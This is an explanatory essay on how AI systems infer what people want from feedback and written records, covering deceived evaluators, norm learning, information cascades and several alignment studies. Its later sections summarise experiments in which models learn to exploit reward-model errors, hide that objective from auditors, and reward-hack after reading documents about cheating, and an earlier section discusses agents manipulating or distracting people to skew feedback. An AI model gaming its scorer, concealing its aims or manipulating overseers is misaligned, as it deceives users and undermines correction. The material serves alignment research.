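If the observer assumes that the director knew about the deletion, it will think that she knowingly rewarded a false report. She would do that with probability 0.05 under T and 0.95 under P, so the observer's belief in T falls from 0.5 to 0.05. If the observer knows that she saw only the finished report, its belief stays at 0.5, because the report looked both accurate and agreeable, and she would have rewarded such a report under either hypothesis. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that she knew about the deletion, its belief falls to 0.34.

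The observer can even learn something true from a successful lie. Suppose the second assistant invents evidence for a false report that contradicts the director, and she believes the report and rewards it. An observer that considers only whether the report was actually accurate sees a reward of 1 for an inaccurate, disagreeable report, which is equally unlikely under T and P. But the director thought she was rewarding an accurate report that she didn't want to hear. An observer that knows this should multiply the odds in favour of T by 19 and end with a belief of 0.95 in T.

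Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the idea of interpreting feedback as a response to what the evaluator thought had happened. They cite an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. A learner that takes this feedback literally will learn to put the hand in front of the ball. If it accounts for what the people thought, it can learn that they want the hand to grasp the ball.

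In one model, an evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour. The true value of a behaviour is the sum, over all features, of each feature's strength times how much she values it. Her feedback is the same sum, calculated with the strengths she believes are present. If the learner knows those beliefs, each piece of feedback gives it an equation for her values.

Suppose the director gives 5 points to a report she thinks is accurate and welcome, and 4 to one she thinks is accurate but unwelcome. If only these two features matter, accuracy is worth 4 points to her and being welcome is worth 1. But she may also care about invented sources. If she has never noticed one, her feedback fits a value of −10 for them just as well as +10.

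Lang and Forré give a similar example about computer code. A reviewer overlooks a security flaw in one block of code, and none of the other blocks she reviews has a flaw. A learner could conclude that she likes security flaws, since that would fit all her feedback. Adding one block with a flaw she notices is enough to correct this conclusion, even though she still overlooks the first flaw. More generally, they prove that her feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour of the agent if each behaviour's features are a weighted sum of the features she believed were present in what she judged.

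So the observer can use one cheat that the director catches to reinterpret many that she missed. If she notices an invented source in an accurate, unwelcome report and gives the report −6, an invented source must be worth −10 to her. The observer can then infer that a false, unwelcome report with an unnoticed invented source, which earned the second assistant 4 points, would have been worth −10 to the director if she had known.

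Even an observer that knows what the director believed may not be able to work out what she wants. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The evaluator's comparisons therefore reveal only an average of the values she gives to the two cases. They are consistent with a very high value for suppressing messages, as long as the value for not suppressing them is low enough to balance it. Lang and colleagues tested learning methods with a simulated evaluator in four versions of their examples. The standard method, which assumes that she sees everything, never found the best policy. A method that was given her beliefs found it in three versions, but they attributed one success to luck because her feedback in that version didn't determine what she wanted.

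Nobody knows another person's beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided the feedback would settle the values of all behaviour given the correct beliefs. Lang and Forré also show that a learner that doesn't know which features the evaluator has in mind can use a broader model, as long as that model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the broader model, the learner will still find the right values. But a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more, so the learner may need more feedback. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but their paper is purely theoretical.

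Sometimes the second assistant's deception will fool the observer as well as the director. This does surprisingly little harm to what the observer learns about the director's preferences, because it shares her false belief and so interprets her reward correctly. But the observer will also think that the second assistant's methods produce accurate reports, and may adopt them in its own work.

### When observers learn from one another

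In the cases so far, only one assistant has been watching. If all the assistants watch one another, a pattern in their behavior may come from the watching and not from the director.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built groups of artificial agents that learned from one another's punishments, with no principal telling them what to do. Each agent could punish others nearby by zapping them with a beam. All agents had access to a public record of who had punished whom and what the punisher had seen just before. The record also included every case in which an agent could have punished another but didn't, which counted as approval.

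Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicted whether the group would punish what the agent was looking at. For a situation c, let Ψ(c) be the predicted probability of punishment, and let z be 1 if the agent in that situation punished and 0 if it didn't. Training reduced the average of

−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)),

which is smallest when Ψ(c) equals the share of such situations in which agents punished. An agent then received a small bonus for punishing when its classifier gave a probability of at least 0.5, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing when the probability was lower. It therefore learned both to punish what the group punished and to avoid being punished itself.

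In one of the two test games, agents planted and ate berries. Berries of a given colour grew faster when more of the field was that colour, so the agents did best if they all planted the same one. Half of the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. All of them preferred eating to planting. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and usually turned grey after eating, so others could see what it had been doing.

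In the berry game, groups with the classifier planted more uniformly and earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the cost of punishments. They also earned more in the pollution-cleanup game. Total punishment stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleanup game, so the agents benefited from using punishment differently rather than less.

Some groups, however, settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't plant, the classifiers learned to approve of planting blue. The agents then punished accordingly, and their punishments became the next training data. Agents also had selfish reasons to zap one another, since a frozen rival can't take berries, but every zap went into the public record as disapproval.

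An office could acquire a rule in the same way. Suppose the assistants comment on one another's drafts, and at first they object at random to 30% of drafts with footnotes. There is a 15% chance that they will object to at least five of any ten such drafts. If they do, a classifier trained on those ten will predict disapproval of footnoted drafts with a probability of at least 0.5. If the assistants gain from joining in, they will object to the next ten as well, confirming the rule. With ten harmless features like this one, there is about an 80% chance that at least one becomes a rule. An observer that arrives later will see everyone object to footnotes and may conclude that the director dislikes them, although she has never mentioned them.

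A successful rule can also remove the evidence that it exists. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. In a test without this limit, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. This may be because, once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped predicting that the group would disapprove. Similarly, a new assistant may see no one corrected for quoting salaries because no one has quoted a salary in years.

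Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than those without a classifier, but worse than those with the full public record. A shared record gives an observer more examples from which to learn what a principal wants, but it also exposes every assistant to the same early accidents.

### Information cascades

A group can settle on a false belief even if nobody punishes anyone and everybody reasons correctly. Economists call this an information cascade. People act one after another, each seeing what earlier people did but not why, until it becomes reasonable for each newcomer to ignore her own evidence and follow them.

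Suppose each assistant has overheard one remark that hints at whether T or P is true, and each hint is independently right two times in three. The assistants choose in turn between writing accurate and agreeable reports. If the first two both choose agreeable reports, the third can infer that both of their hints favoured P. It then chooses agreeable reports too, even if its own hint favours T, because two hints outweigh one. Its choice therefore reveals nothing about its hint, and the fourth assistant is in the same position as the third. If the first two choose differently, their hints cancel out and the third assistant is in the same position as the first.

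The first two hints are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, the next two assistants face the same odds. The group therefore ends up following the wrong hypothesis one time in five, however many assistants there are. If the assistants shared their hints instead of only seeing one another's choices, a large group would almost certainly find the right hypothesis.

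When ten assistants in a row write agreeable reports, only the first two choices carry information, so the odds in favour of P are 4 to 1. If those two assistants overheard the same remark, the odds are only 2 to 1. An observer may mistake the ten reports for ten independent hints and put the odds at 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1.

Cascades are easy to break because they depend on so little evidence. Suppose everyone now sees a correction that multiplies the odds in favour of T by 3. The odds in favour of P fall from 4:1 to about 1.3:1. The next assistant whose hint favours T will then act on it, since that hint doubles the odds in favour of T. Its choice will be the first since the cascade began to give the others new information. In the berry game, by contrast, the pattern persists because agents that depart from it are punished. An observer that wants to learn from its colleagues' choices can ask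 what they knew when they chose, since their hints are better evidence than their choices.

### Influencing what others learn

Agents may also have a reason to interfere with one another's evidence. If one agent learns from a person's behaviour, another can influence what that agent does by changing the person's behaviour.

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) illustrates this with a game about vaccines. Two people have different preferences over two types of vaccine, and each has an AI agent that makes vaccines for her and must learn her preference from her feedback. One agent can poison the other person so that she gives no feedback, and it may gain from this because the other agent will then make different vaccines. Ward says an agent has an incentive to manipulate someone if its best policy influences her actions in a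 way that leaves her worse off.

The observer has an incentive to influence the person it watches if doing so is worth more than seeing what she would have done otherwise. Suppose an observer that works for the director shares a research budget with an assistant that works for the head of sales. If the observer floods the head of sales with queries, she will have no time to correct her assistant, which will then never learn to ask for more of the budget. Suppose this is worth 3 to the observer. If the head of sales and the director want completely different things, the observer loses nothing by sending the queries. But if they want similar things, her corrections also show the observer what the director wants. If that information is worth 4, the observer does better to leave her alone.

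Ward therefore proposes giving agents a shared value prior, an initial assumption that everyone's preferences are similar. This resembles the assumption that lets an observer learn from other agents, but it also gives the observer a reason not to corrupt the evidence.

In a comment on the proposal, Rohin Shah objects that it is a temporary solution at best. Once the observer has learned what it can about the director's preferences, it gains nothing from watching the head of sales but still gains 3 from distracting her. He is also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward accepts both points and isn't sure he endorses the assumption. He suggests that agents might stay uncertain longer if people's preferences change over time or depend on the context. He also notes that an agent that values someone's reactions may interrogate her to get more of them, and that some manipulation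 is itself informative. For example, whether a person gives in to a threat reveals something about what she wants.

Manipulation also harms observers who have no part in it. Suppose the second assistant has begun drafting the director's corrections, and she signs them without reading them. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and its choice doesn't depend on what she wants, an observer can learn nothing about her preferences from her behaviour. He adds that the possibility of manipulation alone makes her preferences unidentifiable. This is strictly true, because any behaviour could then be the manipulator's doing, but an observer that can put a probability on manipulation still learns something. Suppose there is an even chance that the second assistant drafts the corrections, and that it would correct half of all agreeable, false reports regardless of the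 director's preference. A correction then has probability 0.65 under T and 0.30 under P, so it multiplies the odds in favour of T by about 2.2 instead of 8.

A manipulator's actions provide more evidence about the principal's preferences when it has less freedom. If the second assistant drafts only corrections that the director would be willing to sign after reading them, its choices depend on what she wants. An observer that knows about this limit can learn about her preferences from corrections she didn't write.

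## What AI systems learn from human-written records

An observer can learn from a written record how the director treated someone, without having been there. Most of a language model's evidence about what people want comes from such records, because its longest stage of training, pretraining, consists of predicting text. Court rulings describe what a person did, what the judge decided and why. Customer reviews praise or blame businesses, moderators explain why they removed a post, advice columnists tell readers how they should have behaved, and characters in novels reward and punish one another.

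All of this is evidence at one remove. The director's response depends on what she wants, and what somebody writes about it depends on her response. For each preference hypothesis h, the observer has to add up the ways in which the text could have come about:

Pr(text | h) = the sum over all possible events e of Pr(text | e) × Pr(e | h).

Pr(e | h) is the observation model the observer would need even if it had seen the event directly. Pr(text | e) describes how the writer reports events. If the writer would have written the same thing whatever the director did, the text is no evidence about the director.

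### What writing adds

Written records often give reasons. Suppose the observer learns that the director dismissed a forecaster who brought only good news. If she would do this with probability 0.1 under T and 0.05 under P, the dismissal doubles the odds in favour of T. The observer then reads a former employee's account, which says the director told the forecaster she could no longer trust his figures. If she would give that reason for 60% of such dismissals under T but only 4% under P, the dismissal and the reason together multiply the odds by 30.

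Records also cover rare cases. The director may face a question about a colleague's medical leave only once in her career, but courts and advice columnists have dealt with many disclosures of private facts. The observer can read about these cases without disclosing anything or waiting for a colleague to do so.

A single record can contain many people's judgements. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The possible verdicts are that the poster, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or that more information is needed. A reader of thousands of these verdicts can learn what people usually object to and how much they disagree.

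Finally, most records never went through the director's scoring process, so faults in that process can't distort them. A newsletter congratulating the highest-scoring assistant is an exception, because it reflects any faults in the scores.

### How records mislead

People write about what is notable. Suppose the minutes of the director's meetings mention 90% of her corrections but only 5% of the cases in which she let a report stand. As before, she corrects an agreeable, false report with probability 0.8 under T and 0.1 under P. Corrections therefore make up 99% of the recorded cases under T and 67% under P. If the observer doesn't know how many such reports the assistants wrote, each correction in the minutes multiplies the odds in favour of T by about 1.5 instead of 8. Ten corrections multiply the odds by about 50, while an observer that ignored the selection would multiply them by more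 than a billion. If the observer knew that the assistants wrote only eleven such reports, it would recover most of the lost evidence, because the director must have corrected nearly all of them.

People also state values they don't practise. The firm's handbook may tell assistants to report the truth even when it is unwelcome. If a director would approve that sentence with probability 0.95 under T and 0.85 under P, reading it only raises belief in T from 0.5 to 0.53. A note of what she did when an assistant followed the handbook would be much more informative.

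The writer may be wrong or have a motive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the former employee invented the reason for the forecaster's dismissal, and suppose someone inventing a reason would choose this one 30% of the time. The account then multiplies the odds in favour of T by about 5 instead of 30. Posts on the Reddit forum have a similar weakness, because readers judge a conflict from one party's description.

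Most writers have also never met the director, so the observer can't learn from their writing how she differs from other employers, no matter how much it reads.

Most existing records are about humans, and people may hold an AI system to a different standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people to rate how appropriate various ways of dividing money with another person were. They rated the divisions as less appropriate overall when a language model made them on a person's behalf than when a person did. The difference was larger when the recipient got less than half. An AI assistant that learned from records of human employees might therefore overestimate how much people will tolerate from it.

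### Predicting how people judge conduct

Despite these problems, language models can learn a great deal about human judgements from text. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview. In the study, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and language models then estimated the average ratings.

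Estimates by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.68 points and accounted for 89% of the variation between cases. All 555 participants were further from the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025, missed by 0.76 to 0.87 points and came closer to the average than at least 98% of participants. The comparison favours the models, because they were trying to predict the average while participants gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues reply that such a rating is mostly a person's estimate of a shared standard.

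The models' mistakes suggest how text skews their estimates. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants thought of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a private activity that could disturb a service. All four models overestimated the rating for kissing at the movies by between 1.5 and 3 points, perhaps because books and films show the kissing more often than they show other viewers being annoyed by it.

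The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same cases, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, so an observer that consults four models gets fewer than four independent opinions. All the raters lived in one country. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) also summarises earlier work in which models' responses were less diverse than people's and reproduced culturally skewed norms.

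Predicting an average is also different from predicting one principal. Even a perfect forecast of the average would have missed each participant's own ratings by more than 0.68 points. The models' knowledge is a good starting point for an observer that has just begun to work for the director, but the observer still has to learn where she differs from the average.

### Knowing, acting and sharing

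An observer that has read a lot about the director may be able to predict which reports she will praise, and so know that she rewards accuracy. It acts on that knowledge if it writes such reports. It shares the aim behind her rewards if it tries to get the facts right even when nobody will check them.

A learner can know what others do or want without adopting it. Many children in Bandura's study could reproduce an attack on a doll but had chosen not to copy it. Similarly, an assistant can write accurate reports only to get good marks. It will behave just like an assistant that shares the director's aim until it finds an error that she and the source-checking program would miss.

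Researchers can measure these outcomes separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a person who witnesses wrongdoing by someone close to them or more distant, and asks language models what would be morally right, what people would do, and what they themselves would decide. A model that accurately reports what people think is right may still act differently, and its stated decision wouldn't show why it made that choice.

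### A model that read about its scorers

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether a model would act on what it had read about the preferences of reward models. Reward models score responses in place of human judges during training.

The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make. In their fictional world, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days". They also penalise health advice that encourages people to see a doctor. Another AI model wrote 522,670 documents set in this world, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. The documents described a fictional University of Oxford study that had found the errors throughout the industry, and the background story emphasised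 that users didn't like the results.

Marks and colleagues then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three stages. They first trained it to predict the documents. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples exploited 47 of the errors, and the researchers filtered out conversations in which an answer could have exploited any of the other five. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with rewards for exploiting the 47 errors but not the other five. The five held-out errors included preferences for poems followed by extra verses about writing them and for Chinese-language answers that compliment the user.

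To measure the effect, the researchers divided the number of answers that exploited an error by the number that could have done so.

| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the documents | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Any model sometimes puts chocolate in a recipe, so the rates in the top row are above zero. After all three stages, the model exploited the held-out errors far more often, although neither the examples nor the rewards were designed to teach this. When the researchers left out the documents and kept the other two stages, the rate for the held-out errors ended at only 20%. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out errors gave similar results.

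After training on 47 of the 52 errors, the model could have learned 47 separate habits, or it could have learned to do whatever reward models score highly. Only the second explanation predicts that it will also exploit the five errors left out of training. The second was possible because the documents attributed all 52 preferences to reward models.

In a manual check, the researchers found that their filter had missed a few training examples that exploited held-out errors. Because this could have affected the result, they repeated the test without supervised fine-tuning, and the model still learned to exploit the held-out errors. Reinforcement learning could still have rewarded an answer that happened to exploit a held-out error together with a trained one. Marks and colleagues think that if the model did tend to exploit both kinds together, the most likely reason is that it associated both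 with pleasing reward models.

A second test used errors that were in neither the documents nor the training. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor a certain feature, such as blocks of computer code. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer contained a needless code block. To rule out general suggestibility, they compared this with articles that attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. Before supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model's answers barely depended on whose preference the article described. Afterwards, the model adopted preferences attributed to reward models more often than those attributed to the other groups. Some of this effect also appeared without the 522,670 documents, and the researchers couldn't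 explain why.

### Whether reading alone changed its behaviour

Training on the documents taught the model about the errors, but it exploited them about as often as before. On multiple-choice questions about the fictional world, the average probability it gave to the correct answer rose from 42% to 90%. It seems the model learned what reward models score highly but didn't act on it until later training gave it a reason to.

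That conclusion depends on a special tag that the researchers put before each training document. They used the tag to make the model less likely to produce similar text by itself, because they wanted to hide its training from people who would later investigate it. In a footnote, they attribute the flat rates to this tag and report that, without it, the documents alone did make the model exploit the errors more often. The experiment shows that a model can learn a scorer's preferences without acting on them, but because text on the internet has no such tag, it doesn't show that reading about those preferences generally has no effect.

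### Why pleasing the scorer is not alignment

The model learned reward models' preferences by reading about how they had treated other AI systems, then applied those preferences in cases where it had never been trained to follow them. An observer that learns from how a principal treats other agents has to do the same. But the model followed the preferences of the reward models, not those of the people the reward models were supposed to represent.

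In the running example, this is the difference between G and T. The assistant's 200 rewards fitted both hypotheses, but the rewards in this experiment fitted only G, because chocolate in an onion soup earns a reward under G but not under T. The documents had also made clear that users didn't want these answers. So the model had good evidence of both what people wanted and what the scorer rewarded, and it learned to follow the scorer. If a person described alarming symptoms, such a model might not advise them to see a doctor.

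Marks and colleagues set out to produce this behaviour, so their experiment can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces it. It does show that when an agent aims to please a scorer, knowing the scorer better can make the agent worse at serving the people behind the scorer.

It may also be hard to tell from outside which aim an agent has. After the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective, it discussed reward-model errors in response to 3% of probing questions, down from 39%. They asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to the training data and found the objective, the fastest in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. The objective might have been easier to find in a model that had not been trained to conceal it.

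### A replication with another model

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*) repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using the same documents without the tag. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer was the one that exploited more errors. They again held out five errors and removed conversations in which these errors could have come up.

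The model came to exploit both the trained and the held-out errors more often. Before it was trained to conceal its objective, it also told a user that the reward models' preferences "do not reflect actual human preferences". It could therefore describe the difference between what people want and what the reward models reward while continuing to do the latter.

When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out errors less often than it had after reading the documents. They suggest that their filter missed some conversations in which the model could have exploited a held-out error but didn't. Imitating those answers would teach the model not to exploit the error. Training on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers avoids this problem, because the low-scoring answers usually don't exploit the held-out error either, so the comparison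 doesn't discourage exploiting it.

The replication gave weaker evidence that the model would follow any preference a reward model might have. The model was only slightly more likely to adopt a new preference when an article attributed it to reward models, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The corresponding difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku had grown by 11 percentage points during training. Sheshadri and colleagues' model clearly applied what it had read to errors it hadn't practised, but it may not have had the general aim of pleasing reward models.

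### Reading about an AI that cheats

Other documents describe what an AI system is like rather than what a scorer likes. Hu, Wright and colleagues studied how such descriptions affect reward hacking in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 report on preliminary work at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of a request.

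The researchers used an AI model to help write two sets of documents, each describing a fictional world. In one, Claude always hacks its rewards when it can, and its training is vulnerable to this. In the other, Claude never does, its training is secure, and following the user's intent is the most efficient way to earn rewards. The documents discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it. The researchers further trained pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In one task, the model had to list likely donors to a political campaign and was told that the list would be judged only by the number and wealth of the donors. It could cheat by including people who had shown no interest in donating.

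| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "Claude always hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reading therefore changed behaviour in both directions without rewards or demonstrations, but not in every model. The second-largest model didn't cheat more after the first set of documents, and the smallest didn't cheat less after the second, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task.

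The documents also changed Haiku's behaviour on other tests, given after a short round of training that rewarded it only for formatting its answers correctly. The documents about a cheating Claude made it more likely to give political answers that suited the user, and the opposite documents made this less likely. In a programming test, models could cheat by replacing the code that checked their work. Haiku tried this in 0.09% of cases after the documents about a cheating Claude, 0.02% without any documents, and 0.01% after the opposite set.

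More realistic training then removed most of the harm. The researchers tried several versions of supervised training and of reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to replace the checking code fell to zero or to a rate indistinguishable from zero. Deception on the tempting tasks also returned to normal, except after one version of reinforcement learning, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Smaller effects lasted longer. Models that had read about a cheating Claude still hacked slightly more after every kind of training, though some of these differences may be due to chance. Effects on political answers survived most kinds of training but disappeared after supervised training on the data Anthropic used for its products.

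An effect that has disappeared can also return. In another experiment, models reasoned very little about reward after supervised training, whatever they had read. The researchers then put them in an environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had read about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

Hu and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. They used 92 to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) on a single topic and placed them all at the end of pretraining, which made the described facts far more prominent than in an ordinary collection of text.

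### Changing what a model reads about AI from the start

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined how a whole collection of training text affects a model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 550 billion tokens each. This scale, small by current standards, let them compare four models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AI systems faced important decisions. These systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

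The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers generated 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and wrote thousands of artificial documents about situations like the one in each question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training.

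| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% could partly come from practice on similar situations. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence of a general effect. By contrast, the documents about AI behaving badly made a difference only in situations like those they described.

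All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read only ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, while the one that had also read about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. Oddly, the model that had read extra text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training, but they don't have a clear explanation for all of these changes.

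Good documents worked even when they were added late in pretraining. After the later training, models trained on them throughout pretraining took the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

Choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well in a long task, which the researchers couldn't test because the models were too weak. They also couldn't afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. Their later training was simpler than what leading companies use, so it may have removed less of the effect.

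### Evidence about a principal, or a character to imitate

A model can use a story about an AI system in two ways. It may infer what people want from how they respond to the system, or it may take the story as a description of itself and behave as the system does. A story in which the system behaves well and is rewarded encourages good conduct either way. The two uses lead to different behaviour when people object to what the system does or punish it for behaving well.

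| Story | A model that infers what people want and acts on it | A model that takes on the character |
|---|---|---|
| The AI deceives its owners, and they are pleased when they find out | Deceives more | Deceives more |
| The AI deceives its owners, and they are furious | Deceives less | Deceives more |
| The AI is honest, and its owners thank it | Deceives less | Deceives less |
| The AI is honest, and its owners punish it | Deceives more | Deceives less |

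Tice and colleagues' results look more like a model taking on a character than inferring what people want. They define what they measure as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when told to act as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant. Their results for ordinary text also suggest this. Much writing about dangerous AI is fiction, in which people usually fight the machine, or safety research by people trying to prevent such behaviour. A model that inferred human preferences from this writing should have learned that people don't want to be deceived or overruled. Yet the model trained on it chose the misaligned action more often than the model trained without most of it.

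This isn't conclusive, because removing the discussion of AI took out more than 9% of the original pretraining text and may have changed other things. A direct test would compare documents that differ only in how people responded to the AI's conduct, but neither Tice and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues did this.

Hu and colleagues' documents mixed the two kinds of information, since the claim that Claude always cheats describes a character and the claim that its training is easy to cheat describes a scoring process. One result suggests that the information about scoring also mattered. After training on documents in which Claude never cheats, their largest model reasoned about reward more often but cheated less. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents explained that following the user's intent earns the most reward. A model that believed this could seek reward and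 still do what the user wanted, just as an assistant that accepts G will write accurate reports as long as it believes that the process scores accuracy.

Marks and colleagues' model depended more clearly on information about a scorer, since it treated reward models' preferences differently from mathematicians' preferences. But it also needed something like a character. It learned from the documents what reward models prefer, and its later training disposed it to act on those preferences.

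An observer that only takes on a character can go wrong when its principal is unusual. Suppose it has read many stories about loyal assistants who tell their employers the truth. It will probably write accurate reports for the director, which is what she wants if T is true. If she wants agreement instead, it will write the same reports, because nothing it read was about her. An observer that only makes inferences may correctly infer that she wants accuracy, yet fail to correct an error that no one else would find, because learning her preferences doesn't by itself make it aim to satisfy them.
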